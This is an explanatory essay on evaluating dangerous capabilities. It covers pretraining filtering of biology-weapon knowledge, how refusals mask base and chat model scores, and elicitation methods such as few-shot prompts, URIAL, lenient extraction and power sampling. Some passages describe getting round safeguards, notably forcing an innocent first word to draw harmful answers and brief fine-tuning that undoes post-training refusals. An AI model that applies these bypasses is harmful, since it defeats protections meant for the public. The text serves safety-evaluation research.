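Filtering can also be precise enough to remove a capability instead of discouraging its use. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some with text relevant to biological weapons and some without it. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two technical terms from a list compiled from biology papers, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. For the last phase of training, a milder version used a classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless.

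To measure the effect, they used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test that serves as a proxy for knowledge useful to an attacker. Always picking the longest of the four options gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version of 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. On that version, the filtered models scored about as well as chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't drop.

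Refusals can't explain these scores, because the models had no formal instruction tuning and didn't have to write an answer. The team also tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps, but the models recovered little. By contrast, a few hundred steps of training are typically enough to undo safeguards added in post-training. A capability that returns after a little training was probably still mostly in the weights, but one that remains absent after a lot of training on the right subject was probably missing.

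The filtered models could still use the knowledge they lacked when a prompt supplied it, though. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 more questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. A chat model with a search tool could therefore do much better on a hazardous task than its base model's closed-book score suggests.

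A filter may also remove less than its designers intended. Li and colleagues showed this in a small artificial world of drugs and their effects. They removed all statements of the form "heart failure can be caused by drug B" but kept those of the form "drug B leads to heart failure", since patients have good reasons to ask about side effects. After instruction tuning, the model refused direct questions about how to cause harm. But when the researchers forced it to begin its response with an innocent word, it gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time, so it had inferred the missing statements from the remaining ones. Removing every mention of harmful effects nearly eliminated these answers, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. The model had only 135 million weights and its world was very simple, so the percentages won't apply to real systems. Still, the result shows that a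 base model may be able to answer questions about a subject even if its developer says it filtered that subject out.

Outsiders often can't check what a developer filtered out of its pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues note that by 2025 several leading developers had mentioned filtering out harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they evaluated the result.

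### How this changes the comparison

Suppose a base model and its chat version could each solve 80 of 100 dangerous questions, the prompts bring out all of this capability, and refusals are unrelated to difficulty. With the average refusal rates from the 2024 experiment, the scores would be:

base model: 0.8 × 0.52 = 41.6%

chat model: 0.8 × 0.10 = 8%

The base model scores 33.6 points higher than the chat model, but refusals lower the chat model's score by 72 points, from the 80% it could reach without them. If the base model refused as often as the Qwen base model, 97.5% of the time, it would score just 2%, and a careless tester would conclude that it knows almost nothing about the subject.

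Dividing the base score by the share of questions answered corrects the score in the first case, since 41.6 / 0.52 = 80. It hardly helps in the second, because the Qwen model would answer only two or three questions out of 100. Those are far too few for a reliable estimate, and they may not be typical of the rest.

Even with a corrected base score, it isn't obvious how much of the 72-point gap refusal training caused. If the developers had done only the rest of post-training, the model might have kept refusing 48% of the questions, in which case refusal training lowered the score by 33.6 points. Or learning to follow instructions might have removed those refusals, in which case refusal training lowered the score by all 72 points. Testing a helpful-only model would distinguish these two cases, provided its developers didn't also train it to overcome the refusals left from pretraining.

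Filtered knowledge creates the opposite risk, that testers will think refusals are hiding a capability the model doesn't have. On a four-option test, a base model that knows nothing about the subject gets about 25% by guessing. If its chat version refuses 90% of the questions and guesses on the rest, it scores 2.5%. The masking formula from the previous section then gives 2.5 / 0.1 − 2.5 = 22.5 points, all of which are correct guesses lost to refusals. Testers can catch this by comparing the base score with chance before they calculate any masking.

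## How can a base model be made to show what it can do?

A base model can score below its capability because it refuses, but more often the cause is that the prompt doesn't lead to an answer, or leads to one the grader can't read. Testers can fix this in several ways without changing the weights, and their choice can move a score by more than 50 points.

### One question in three formats

Take a simple arithmetic question:

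> A train leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?

The answer is 16:15. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) report in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that base models given a plain request tend to repeat it, write more questions, add background information, or answer in a way that people don't find helpful. Here the model might continue with "A second train leaves at 15:10", or it might answer 16:15 and then invent and solve three more exercises. A grading program that reads the last time given would mark the second response wrong.

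A few-shot prompt puts solved problems first:

> Problem: A film starts at 19:50 and lasts 100 minutes. When does it end?
> Solution: 100 minutes is 1 hour and 40 minutes. One hour after 19:50 is 20:50, and 40 minutes later it is 21:30. The answer is 21:30.
>
> Problem: A shop opens at 08:15 and a delivery comes 50 minutes later. When does it come?
> Solution: 45 minutes after 08:15 is 09:00, and 5 minutes later it is 09:05. The answer is 09:05.
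>
> Problem: A train leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?
> Solution:

The most likely continuation is now a solution in the same style, and the grader can look for the time after "The answer is". The examples also show the steps, so the model will probably convert the 95 minutes into hours before answering. The tester cuts off the output when the model starts a new "Problem".

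In a log-likelihood test, the prompt lists the options and the model writes nothing:

> Problem: A train leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?
> A. 15:35  B. 16:05  C. 16:15  D. 16:35
> The answer is

The tester reads the probability the model gives each answer letter as the next token. Suppose A gets 2%, B 5%, C 9% and D 4%, and the other 80% goes to continuations that aren't letters. Plečko and colleagues divide each letter's probability by the total for all the letters, which here would give C 9/20, or 45%. Models can also favour an option because of its letter, so the researchers repeat the test with the answers in different orders (four options have 24 possible orders) and average the results.

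This format works even for a model that hardly ever answers when asked. But it doesn't let the model write out its working, so a model that could solve the train problem in two written steps may still give the wrong letter the highest probability. A low log-likelihood score can also result from the wording of the prompt. Plečko's team tested what models know about the US population, for example how many people of a given age have used marijuana. When the options were the possible answers for one person, such as yes and no, the best average score was 22 out of 100. When the prompt asked for the percentage and the options were ranges, the best average score was 41.

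### Prompts built from examples

Few-shot prompting assumes that the tester can supply worked examples similar to the test problems, and that the model will copy their method and format but not their numbers. The tester has to do some writing, and the examples make the prompt for every question longer. On a test of dangerous knowledge, similar examples would contain dangerous answers. Harmless examples in the same format avoid this, though they may help the model less.

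A base model can be prompted with sample answers alone, without the questions. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, mainly studied this as a form of training, but they report that it also works in a prompt: after a few sample answers, a base model can respond appropriately to new instructions. The method assumes that the model learned during pretraining how requests and answers go together, and only needs to be shown what an answer looks like. It suits capability measurement better than ordinary examples do in one respect, because the prompt contains no solved problem from which the model could learn how to get from a question to an answer. However, it also gives the model less guidance on what the task requires.

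The same experiments show how much a base model's apparent ability depends on the type of test. An and colleagues found that their base models rarely gave valid responses to everyday instructions. Yet on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model averaged 59.9%, compared with 56.2% after they instruction-tuned it on a standard dataset.

### Imitating an assistant

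Few-shot prompts suit tests with short answers. For open-ended requests, Lin and colleagues developed URIAL, a prompt that makes the text look like a record of conversations with a helpful assistant. The idea came from comparing base and chat models token by token. The team had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 requests, then fed each answer to the base model one token at a time and checked the probability it assigned to the next token. The chat model's token was the base model's top-ranked token in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The tokens where the two models differed most were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", or part of warnings and refusals.

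Lin's team concluded that the knowledge in a chat model's answers comes mostly from pretraining. The comparison somewhat favors the base model, because at each position it was given everything the chat model had written so far, and continuing a good solution is easier than finding one.

The URIAL prompt begins by describing a helpful, polite and honest assistant, then gives three requests with example answers. The answers are written in a chatbot's style, with a friendly opening, numbered points and a short summary. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long, and it adds little computation because the tester can process it once and reuse the result for every question.

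GPT-4 rated the responses to 800 ordinary requests on scales from 1 to 5. With only a simple template around the request, the Llama 2 7B base model scored 3.05 for helpfulness. Plain examples raised this to 3.32 and URIAL to 4.22, slightly above the chat version's 4.10. The Mistral 7B base model with URIAL also scored higher than its instruction-tuned version (4.57 against 4.36). These scores are GPT-4's ratings and don't measure how many answers were correct. GPT-4 may also favor responses to a prompt written in the style of ChatGPT, which comes from the same company. Lin and colleagues say that coding and mathematics may still require training.

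URIAL has a drawback as a reference without refusals because its prompt includes one. One of its three examples is a request for the best way to torture a friend, and the sample answer declines and offers other advice. The prompt also describes the assistant as able to refuse. With this prompt, the safety rating of the Llama 2 7B base model on harmful requests rose from 1.57 to 4.29.

A dialogue prompt can make a base model's answers safer even without the torture example. When Lin's team kept only a harmless example about renewable energy, the safety rating of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model still rose from 1.50 to 4.88, probably because of the description of the assistant. A safety rating isn't a refusal rate, but a similar description also made Pythia refuse far more often. A tester who uses a dialogue prompt should therefore remove everything about safety from it and count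 any refusals that remain.

### Answers that the grader can't read

A base model may solve a problem and get no credit because the answer is in the wrong place. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, graded the same kind of output from Qwen2.5 base models under strict and lenient rules. The prompt had no examples and told the model to put its final answer in a box. Under the strict rule, they accepted only boxed answers. Under the lenient rule, they also looked for phrases that announce an answer and for answers in the closing lines, then graded the last valid candidate.

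Switching from strict to lenient answer extraction raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 4.2% to 61.8%. It raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 13.6% to 56.5%, so the larger model scored higher only under the strict rule. On LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, lenient extraction raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score only from 10.1% to 10.6%. In most of its failures there, the model apparently didn't write a working program, which no extraction rule can fix.

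Lenient extraction takes almost no compute, but the program must be able to identify the model's final answer without knowing the correct one. Hassid's rule meets this condition because it selects a candidate before comparing it with the answer key. A rule that gave credit if the correct number appeared anywhere would reward a model for listing many numbers. Testers should apply the same rule to the chat model. It will gain less because its answers usually follow the required format, but using a strict rule for one model and a lenient rule for the other would make the comparison meaningless.

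### Sampling more, or sampling differently

A base model's output varies a lot from one attempt to the next, so a single attempt may not show what the model can do. Repeated sampling, scored with pass@k, gives the model k attempts, but the compute required grows in proportion to k. The method also depends on someone being able to recognise the correct attempt, which is realistic for code that can be checked by running it but much less so for medical advice.

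The tester can also make each attempt better. The usual way is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens. At a low temperature, it picks the most likely next token more often. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, propose a method called power sampling, which favours responses that are likely as a whole. If p(x) is the probability that the base model gives to a complete response x, power sampling tries to draw responses with probability proportional to

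p(x)^α

They mostly use α = 4. A response that was twice as likely as another then becomes 16 times as likely.

This differs from lowering the temperature, which only considers one token at a time. Suppose a solution can start in two ways. Opening A leads to a single solution with a probability of 44%, and opening B leads to two different solutions with 28% each. With α = 2, the two methods give the openings these weights:

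low temperature: A = 0.44² = 0.194, B = (0.28 + 0.28)² = 0.314

power sampling: A = 0.44² = 0.194, B = 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157

Low temperature favours B because its solutions are more likely in total, while power sampling favours A because it leads to the single most likely solution. Karan and Du argue that power sampling therefore helps with reasoning, where an attractive first step can lead to a series of weak continuations.

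Nobody can calculate the weights of all possible responses, so the method approximates them by rewriting. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps the new version with probability

min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new | old)])

Here q(new | old) is the probability that the rewriting step turns the old version into the new one, and q(old | new) is the probability of the reverse. The correction stops the program from favouring versions just because the rewriting step produces them often. After ten rewrites, the model writes the next block. The average response on MATH-500 takes 8.84 times as many tokens this way as with ordinary sampling. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) presents a variant guided by the model's uncertainty about the next token.

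Karan and Du's results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model can be set beside those of Hassid's team, who tested the same model on the same problems:

| How the testers ran Qwen2.5 7B | MATH-500 score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, only boxed answers count | 4.2% | Hassid and colleagues |
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.8% | Karan and Du |
| Base model, lenient extraction | 61.8% | Hassid and colleagues |
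| Base model, low temperature | 62.8% | Karan and Du |
| Base model, power sampling | 70.6% | Karan and Du |
| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 74.0% | Karan and Du |

The two teams used different prompts, so differences between their rows can't be attributed to single causes. But the apparent gain from training falls from 70 points with the first row as the baseline to three or four with the fifth. In Karan and Du's results, changing the temperature, which takes little compute, provided 13 of the 21 points gained over ordinary sampling. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, power sampling reached 62.2% and the model trained on mathematics reached 56.1%.

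Power sampling requires access to the model's probabilities and assumes that likely responses tend to be correct. Karan and Du saw this pattern in mathematics, but where many people share a misconception, it may be the most likely answer. One of the three models they call "base", Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, was already instruction-tuned, so only the two Qwen models provide evidence about base models.

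The method could also make a base model refuse dangerous questions more often, even though it helps in mathematics. Karan and Du didn't test this. A refusal is often short and uses one of a few stock phrases, while a real answer can take many forms, each very unlikely on its own. Suppose a base model refuses with the same sentence 20% of the time and otherwise gives one of 100 equally likely answers, each with a probability of 0.8%. Even with α = 2, the refusal has a weight of 0.2² = 0.04 and the answers together have 100 × 0.008² = 0.0064, so the model would refuse 86% of the time.

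### The January 2026 comparison

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared eight base models, ranging from 0.6 billion to about a trillion weights, with their instruction-tuned versions. The tests included GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems) and MedCalc (about 1,000 medical calculations, such as doses and risk scores). Each model got 20 attempts per problem, and the paper reported pass@20, the share of problems solved at least once in those attempts.

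Without solved examples in the prompt, most of the base models did far better on GSM8K than their instruction-tuned versions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model scored 90.8%, and its instruction-tuned version scored 58.2%. With eight examples, the scores were 95.4% and 91.5%. On MedCalc without examples, six of the eight base models scored higher than their instruction-tuned versions.

However, the team tested the base and instruction-tuned models under very different conditions. It varied the base models' 20 attempts by starting each with a different first token, then used a small language model to find the answer in each output. The instruction-tuned models ran at a temperature of 0.05, where repeated attempts are almost identical, so in effect they had little more than one try. They also had to write their answers in JSON, a strict data format.

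Something other than mathematical skill seems to have held the instruction-tuned models back. Without examples, the smallest of them, with 0.6 billion weights, scored 84.8% on GSM8K, while Kimi K2, with about a trillion, scored 67.6%. The small model is unlikely to be better at school mathematics. With examples, Kimi K2 scored 95.8%, so the format was probably the problem. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try the same sampling method on both kinds of model, and leave this to future work.

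Their results for the base models alone are more useful here, because they show how solved examples change the score:

| Base model | GSM8K, no examples | Change with 8 examples | MedCalc, no examples | Change with 1 example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.50 | −3.25 | 42.69 | +9.36 |
| SmolLM 3B | 86.50 | +6.75 | 61.89 | −17.10 |
| Llama 3B | 56.71 | +17.21 | 62.08 | −15.66 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.65 | −4.70 | 52.05 | +20.35 |
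| Qwen3 14B | 97.72 | −1.51 | 70.11 | +8.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.82 | +4.55 | 51.67 | +9.93 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.59 | +0.53 | 62.99 | +16.00 |
| Kimi K2 | 98.86 | −0.98 | 76.22 | +13.18 |

Examples raised the scores of four models on GSM8K and lowered those of the other four. The most striking case is the 3-billion-parameter Llama, whose score rose from 56.71 to 73.92 on GSM8K but fell from 62.08 to 46.42 on MedCalc. If both changes are real, examples can bring out a model's ability on one test and suppress it on another.

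The loss on MedCalc may be a copying error, though. In six of MedCalc's seven categories, the Llama model's scores without examples match SmolLM's to the second decimal, and in the seventh they differ by less than a point. Two unrelated models are very unlikely to match this closely. The 62.08 is also ten points higher than the 70-billion-parameter Llama's score. The smallest Qwen model's 52.05 with one example is doubtful too, because all of its category scores match those of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen without examples. The GSM8K gain has no such problem. The table supports the claim that examples can help or harm, but the 16-point loss shouldn't be used as evidence for it.

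The choice of grading program also affected the scores. On MATH-500, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3 14B scored 10.8 points below its base model with one program and 0.8 points below it with another. Munjal's team checked some cases by hand and found that one program had rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model used a different typesetting command for the fraction.

### What twenty attempts can show

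A high pass@20 shows that the model produces a correct answer at least occasionally. It doesn't show that the model can tell which of its answers is correct, and it says little about knowledge if guessing is easy. On a four-option test, random guessing succeeds at least once in 20 tries with probability

1 − 0.75^20 = 99.7%

Even if there are ten possible answers, the figure is 88%.

Guessing probably affects the MedCalc results. Many of the questions on risk, severity and diagnosis ask for a clinical score, which is usually a small whole number. In the diagnosis category, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen base model had a pass@20 of 93.3%, close to Kimi K2's 96.7%. Kimi K2 is more than a thousand times larger, so the Qwen model is unlikely to be nearly as good at diagnosis. Its 20 varied attempts probably covered most of the plausible scores. On questions that ask for a date, where guessing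 hardly ever works, the Qwen model scored 5.0% and Kimi K2 scored 68.3%.

Pass@1 avoids most of this problem, but it misses answers the model finds only sometimes. Testers should report both, with the same number of attempts and equally varied sampling for the two models. On tests with few possible answers, they should also report what random guessing would score with the same number of attempts.

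### Searching for the best prompt

After accounting for luck and guessing, a base model's best score across prompts is a lower bound on its capability. If it scores 50% with one prompt and 62% with another, it can do at least 62%, and a third prompt might get 70%. A low score after trying many prompts makes it more likely that the model lacks the capability, but cannot prove it.

The comparison also requires equal effort for both models. If a tester tries 20 prompts on the base model and only one on the chat model, the tester has 20 chances to find a prompt that suits the base model and only one to find a prompt that suits the chat model. Each model should get the same number of candidate prompts and a similar amount of computation per question. The prompts themselves can differ, since a base model may need solved examples and a chat model works best with the format from its training. Karan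 and Du's comparison used unequal computation, because the base model used almost nine times as many tokens as usual while the trained model had no extra computation when answering.

Choosing the best of many prompts also inflates the score through luck. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true success rate of 60%, and the tester tries each on 100 questions. Each measured score has a standard error of about 5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 69% on average. On new questions, that prompt would fall back to 60%.

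The solution is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and measure the score on another. With 300 questions, a tester could try 20 prompts per model on the first 100, then run each model's best prompt once on the other 200. The same applies to every setting the tester adjusts, including the temperature and the extraction rule. Karan and Du compared values of α on MATH-500, where they also report their main results. The resulting bias is probably small, because accuracy hardly changed for values above 2. Some tests are too short to divide, such as the 30 problems in one year of AIME, but the tester can choose the prompt on problems from earlier years.

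## Does post-training add capability or only bring it out?

Prompting can't bring out a skill that the base model doesn't have. If post-training adds skills, even a perfectly prompted base model will score lower than the chat model would without refusals, so the gap between the two models' measured scores will understate how much refusals lower the chat model's score.

If post-training only brings out capabilities the base model already has, a tester can use a well-prompted base model as a substitute for a chat model that never refuses. Researchers disagree about how often post-training adds no new capability, in large part because they study very different amounts and kinds of post-training.

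### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known argument that post-training adds little. The team fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama base model on only 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of requests and answers, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. Human judges rated the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's for 43% of test prompts. A thousand examples can't teach a model much about the world, so most of what it knew must have come from pretraining. The paper's "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people.

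Lin and colleagues found that base and chat models mostly preferred the same next token, which fits this hypothesis. But *LIMA* shows only that a little post-training is enough to make a good conversational assistant, not that further post-training adds nothing. Developers now do much more, and Tülu 3's instruction tuning alone used more than 900 times as many prompts as LIMA's.

### How a base model catches up

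Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code is the hardest case for the hypothesis because it raises scores so much. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether this training teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes. For mathematics, they compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. They gave both versions the same prompt, without solved examples. The main set of trained models had received rewards only for correct answers, so refusal training did not contribute to the difference between versions.

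The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a test has 100 problems. The base model can solve 80 of them, but only in one attempt out of ten, and it never solves the other 20. The trained model solves 50 problems in nine attempts out of ten and never solves the rest. The expected scores are:

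base model: pass@k = 80% × (1 − 0.9^k)

trained model: pass@k = 50% × (1 − 0.1^k)

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 45.0% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 52.1% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 79.6% | 50.0% |

During a single training run, Yue's team saw the share of training problems that the model solved on the first attempt rise from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Training made the model more useful to someone who wants one good answer, but the model solved fewer problems overall.

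But the curves can't show which problems each model solves. In the example, ten of the 50 problems that the trained model solves could be among the 20 that the base model never solves, and the table would look the same. Yue and colleagues therefore compared individual problems. On the 2024 AIME, the base model had at least one success on nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

They also checked whether the trained model's solutions would surprise the base model, using a measure called perplexity:

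perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | problem, earlier tokens))

T is the number of tokens in the solution, and p is the probability the base model gives each token. A perplexity of 2 means that the geometric mean of these probabilities is one half. The trained model's solutions had low perplexities, similar to those of the solutions the base model was most likely to write. This supports the view that training selected solutions the base model already produced, but the check covered only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

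Whether training "added" an ability also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 12% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. For misuse, such a rare success matters mainly when the user can recognise it.

### Lucky guesses and longer training

One objection to these results is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. A guess that is right only 2% of the time has a 92.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. Luck could even make the curves cross, because a base model tries many different numbers, while a trained model may keep repeating the same wrong one.

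Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems, which a model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, 24 of the base model's 25 hard problems had at least one sound solution, as did 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME, where the sample is very small, the figures were five of six for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and four of six for the trained model. So luck accounts for some of the successes but apparently not most, and it helps both models. The same crossing also appeared in programming tests, where guessing hardly ever works, but the starting models there weren't base models, because they had already been through instruction tuning or similar training.

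Another reply is that the training was too short. Yue's team left open whether more reinforcement learning would take a model beyond its base. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, reports that it can: after more than 2,000 steps on a broad mix of tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved some problems that its starting model had failed on every attempt. That starting model had already trained on a stronger model's solutions, so the result doesn't directly compare a base model with its post-trained version. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base if the training follows a curriculum.

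Allen-Zhu (2025) argues in *Physics of Language Models* that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens reasoning the base model already has, although prolonged training can expand it. This middle position seems the fairest reading of the evidence. For testers, a base model given many attempts is therefore a reasonable substitute for a model that has had brief reinforcement learning, but a riskier one for a model that has had prolonged training.

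Yue and colleagues don't claim that all post-training leaves a model's limits unchanged. They also tested distillation, in which a model trains on worked solutions from a stronger one. The distilled version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model scored well above its base model at every number of attempts they tried. Since the solutions came from another model, they could contain methods the base model had never used.

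### Post-training without pretraining

If fine-tuning only brings out what pretraining taught, it should do nothing for a model without pretraining. Hassid and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning four Qwen2.5 base models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and versions of the same networks with random weights. Both kinds of model were trained on the same worked solutions, either about 3.2 million for mathematics or 2.6 million for programming. Each run covered about 100 billion tokens. Both datasets had already been filtered to remove questions that closely resembled the test problems.

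A third version was first pretrained on 10 billion tokens of general text, less than a thousandth of the 18 trillion used to train the real base models. The table gives the share of problems solved in a single attempt, with lenient answer extraction for the base models.

| Model and test | Base model | Fine-tuned from random weights | Fine-tuned after short pretraining | Fine-tuned after full pretraining |
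|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 8.7% | 74.4% | 70.4% | 90.1% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 61.8% | 79.5% | 88.0% | 93.6% |
| 14B, competition mathematics | 4.3% | 29.0% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| 7B, LiveCodeBench | 10.6% | 44.4% | 52.3% | 58.7% |
| 14B, LiveCodeBench | 8.8% | 51.0% | 53.9% | 60.3% |

A network with random weights has no skills to bring out, so everything it can do comes from the fine-tuning data. The 14-billion-parameter network learned enough from that data to solve half of the programming problems, and full pretraining added only nine points. This is strong evidence against the superficial alignment hypothesis as a general claim about modern post-training.

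Fine-tuning may not have added 51 of the pretrained model's 60 points, because the model may have learned some of the same skills in both pretraining and fine-tuning. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter base model could solve most of the problems without fine-tuning. On LiveCodeBench, the same base model reached only 18.8% with five attempts, while the fine-tuned model reached 58.7% with one. Much of that gain is probably new capability, although the base model was tested without solved examples, which may have lowered its score.

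The gains were also narrow. Even with full pretraining, models fine-tuned on mathematics did badly at programming, and vice versa. Hassid and colleagues acknowledge that mathematics and competitive programming suit their experiment because these tasks require little knowledge of the world. The experiment also didn't include reinforcement learning, which requires a model that already gets some answers right, because otherwise there is nothing to reward.

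This suggests that how well a base model indicates its chat version's dangerous capabilities depends on the subject. Developers train their chat models heavily on programming, so a base model's score could greatly understate how well its chat version would write attack software without refusals. The base model is a better guide on a test of obscure facts about viruses if post-training contained little on the subject, because most of what the chat model knows about it must then come from pretraining.

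### Skills that short post-training can't supply

Allen-Zhu argues that some skills are hard to add after pretraining. Part of the evidence comes from 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, nearly all of which Allen-Zhu trained from scratch on a trillion tokens. In one test, the model is given the birth years of three people and told that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. It must then give the birth year of one of the second three, which requires following one link and then looking up a year. Picking one of the three years at random would be right 33.3% of the time.

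Hardly any of the models did better than that. Transformers, the standard design for language models, got about 50% at 8 billion parameters, but most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. With the same amount of unrelated text, transformers of every size still scored at least 99.5% when the question asked for a year that the text stated directly, so their difficulty was in connecting two facts, not in finding one.

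These experiments measure base models only. The claim that later training can't easily fill such gaps rests on two earlier studies in the same series. In one, a model pretrained only on error-free mathematics solutions didn't learn to correct mistakes. Light fine-tuning, which adjusts a small number of added weights, didn't teach it to do so. Fine-tuning all the weights worked only if it lasted about as long as pretraining. In the other study, models could recall facts but struggled to compare or classify them unless they wrote the facts down first.

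Allen-Zhu's claim conflicts less with Hassid's results than it seems to, because it is about short post-training. Allen-Zhu accepts that very long training can teach new skills, but would call it continued pretraining. Hassid's fine-tuning used 100 billion tokens, which is closer to that kind of training. *LIMA* used only 1,000 examples, from which a model can learn how to present its answers but little else.

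The birth-year test may also understate the models' ability because it requires them to give the year directly. The second of the earlier studies suggests that a model that has learned in post-training to write out the intermediate step might do much better without any new ability to connect facts silently. A low base score could therefore mean either that the skill is missing or that the model needs a different way of answering.

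### Practice with the test format

A third possible explanation for a higher score after post-training is that the model has practised the kind of question on the test, without knowing more or getting better at answering people's requests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It differs from cheating, where the test questions themselves get into the training data. A model that trains on thousands of other multiple-choice questions gets better at multiple choice without having seen any question from the test.

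They studied 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers began to report practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. To compare old and new models fairly, the team accounted for F, the amount of computation each model's pretraining used:

score = r + a × max(0, log F − f) + θ × N

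Here r is the score from random guessing, and f is the point at which models start to exceed it. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K.

Next, they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material and tested them again. The material was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved a lot, some from the level of random guessing, while newer ones improved little. The newer models' estimated advantage fell to −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K. The GSM8K estimate has a standard error of 3.2 points, so a difference of a few points could remain.

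The team then tried to create the gap artificially, using only older models. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on the practice material and compared the copies with the originals. The copies' lead was slightly larger than the newer models' lead had been. When the team trained both groups further on that material, the lead disappeared.

The last experiment changed the test format instead of the models. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, are normally scored by the log-likelihood of each answer's full text, and newer models had no significant advantage on them. When the team listed the options with letters and asked for a letter, the newer models outperformed older ones. Scoring MMLU by the full text of the answers removed the newer models' advantage on that test.

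This last result is the clearest evidence that format matters, because it involves no training. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches some mathematics as well as familiarity with the task. The older models may therefore have caught up partly by learning mathematics that the newer ones had already learned. On two harder tests, equal practice reduced the newer models' lead by only 19% and 33%. The team suggests that the practice material was a poor match for the tests. Questions on one test had ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. After the team cut the test questions to four options, the newer models' remaining lead was no longer statistically significant.

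Chat models get this kind of practice in post-training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that instruction-tuning datasets usually contain some benchmark material, and that developers now design post-training partly to raise benchmark scores. When a chat model beats its base model on a multiple-choice test, some of the gain may therefore come from practice with the format. That practice can hide the effect of refusal training, because it raises the chat model's score on the questions it does answer.

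### Fine-tuning as elicitation

Fine-tuning can also show what a model is close to being able to do. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took checkpoints from the pretraining of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. With a few-shot prompt, the weaker checkpoints did no better than chance on GSM8K and MMLU. After fine-tuning on the task, weaker checkpoints rose above chance, and the more examples they trained on, the weaker a checkpoint could be and still succeed. The team described the pattern with

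E(D) = a × (log D)^b + c

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. E is the pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) below which models begin to beat chance. By extrapolating down to the few examples in a few-shot prompt, the team could sometimes predict when larger models would succeed without fine-tuning, using only models trained with a quarter as much computation.

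The shift can be large. The older models in Dominguez-Olmedo's study began to succeed on MMLU at about the size of Pythia 6.9B. After training on 64,000 practice examples, they began to succeed at about the size of Pythia 410M, with roughly one seventeenth of the computation.

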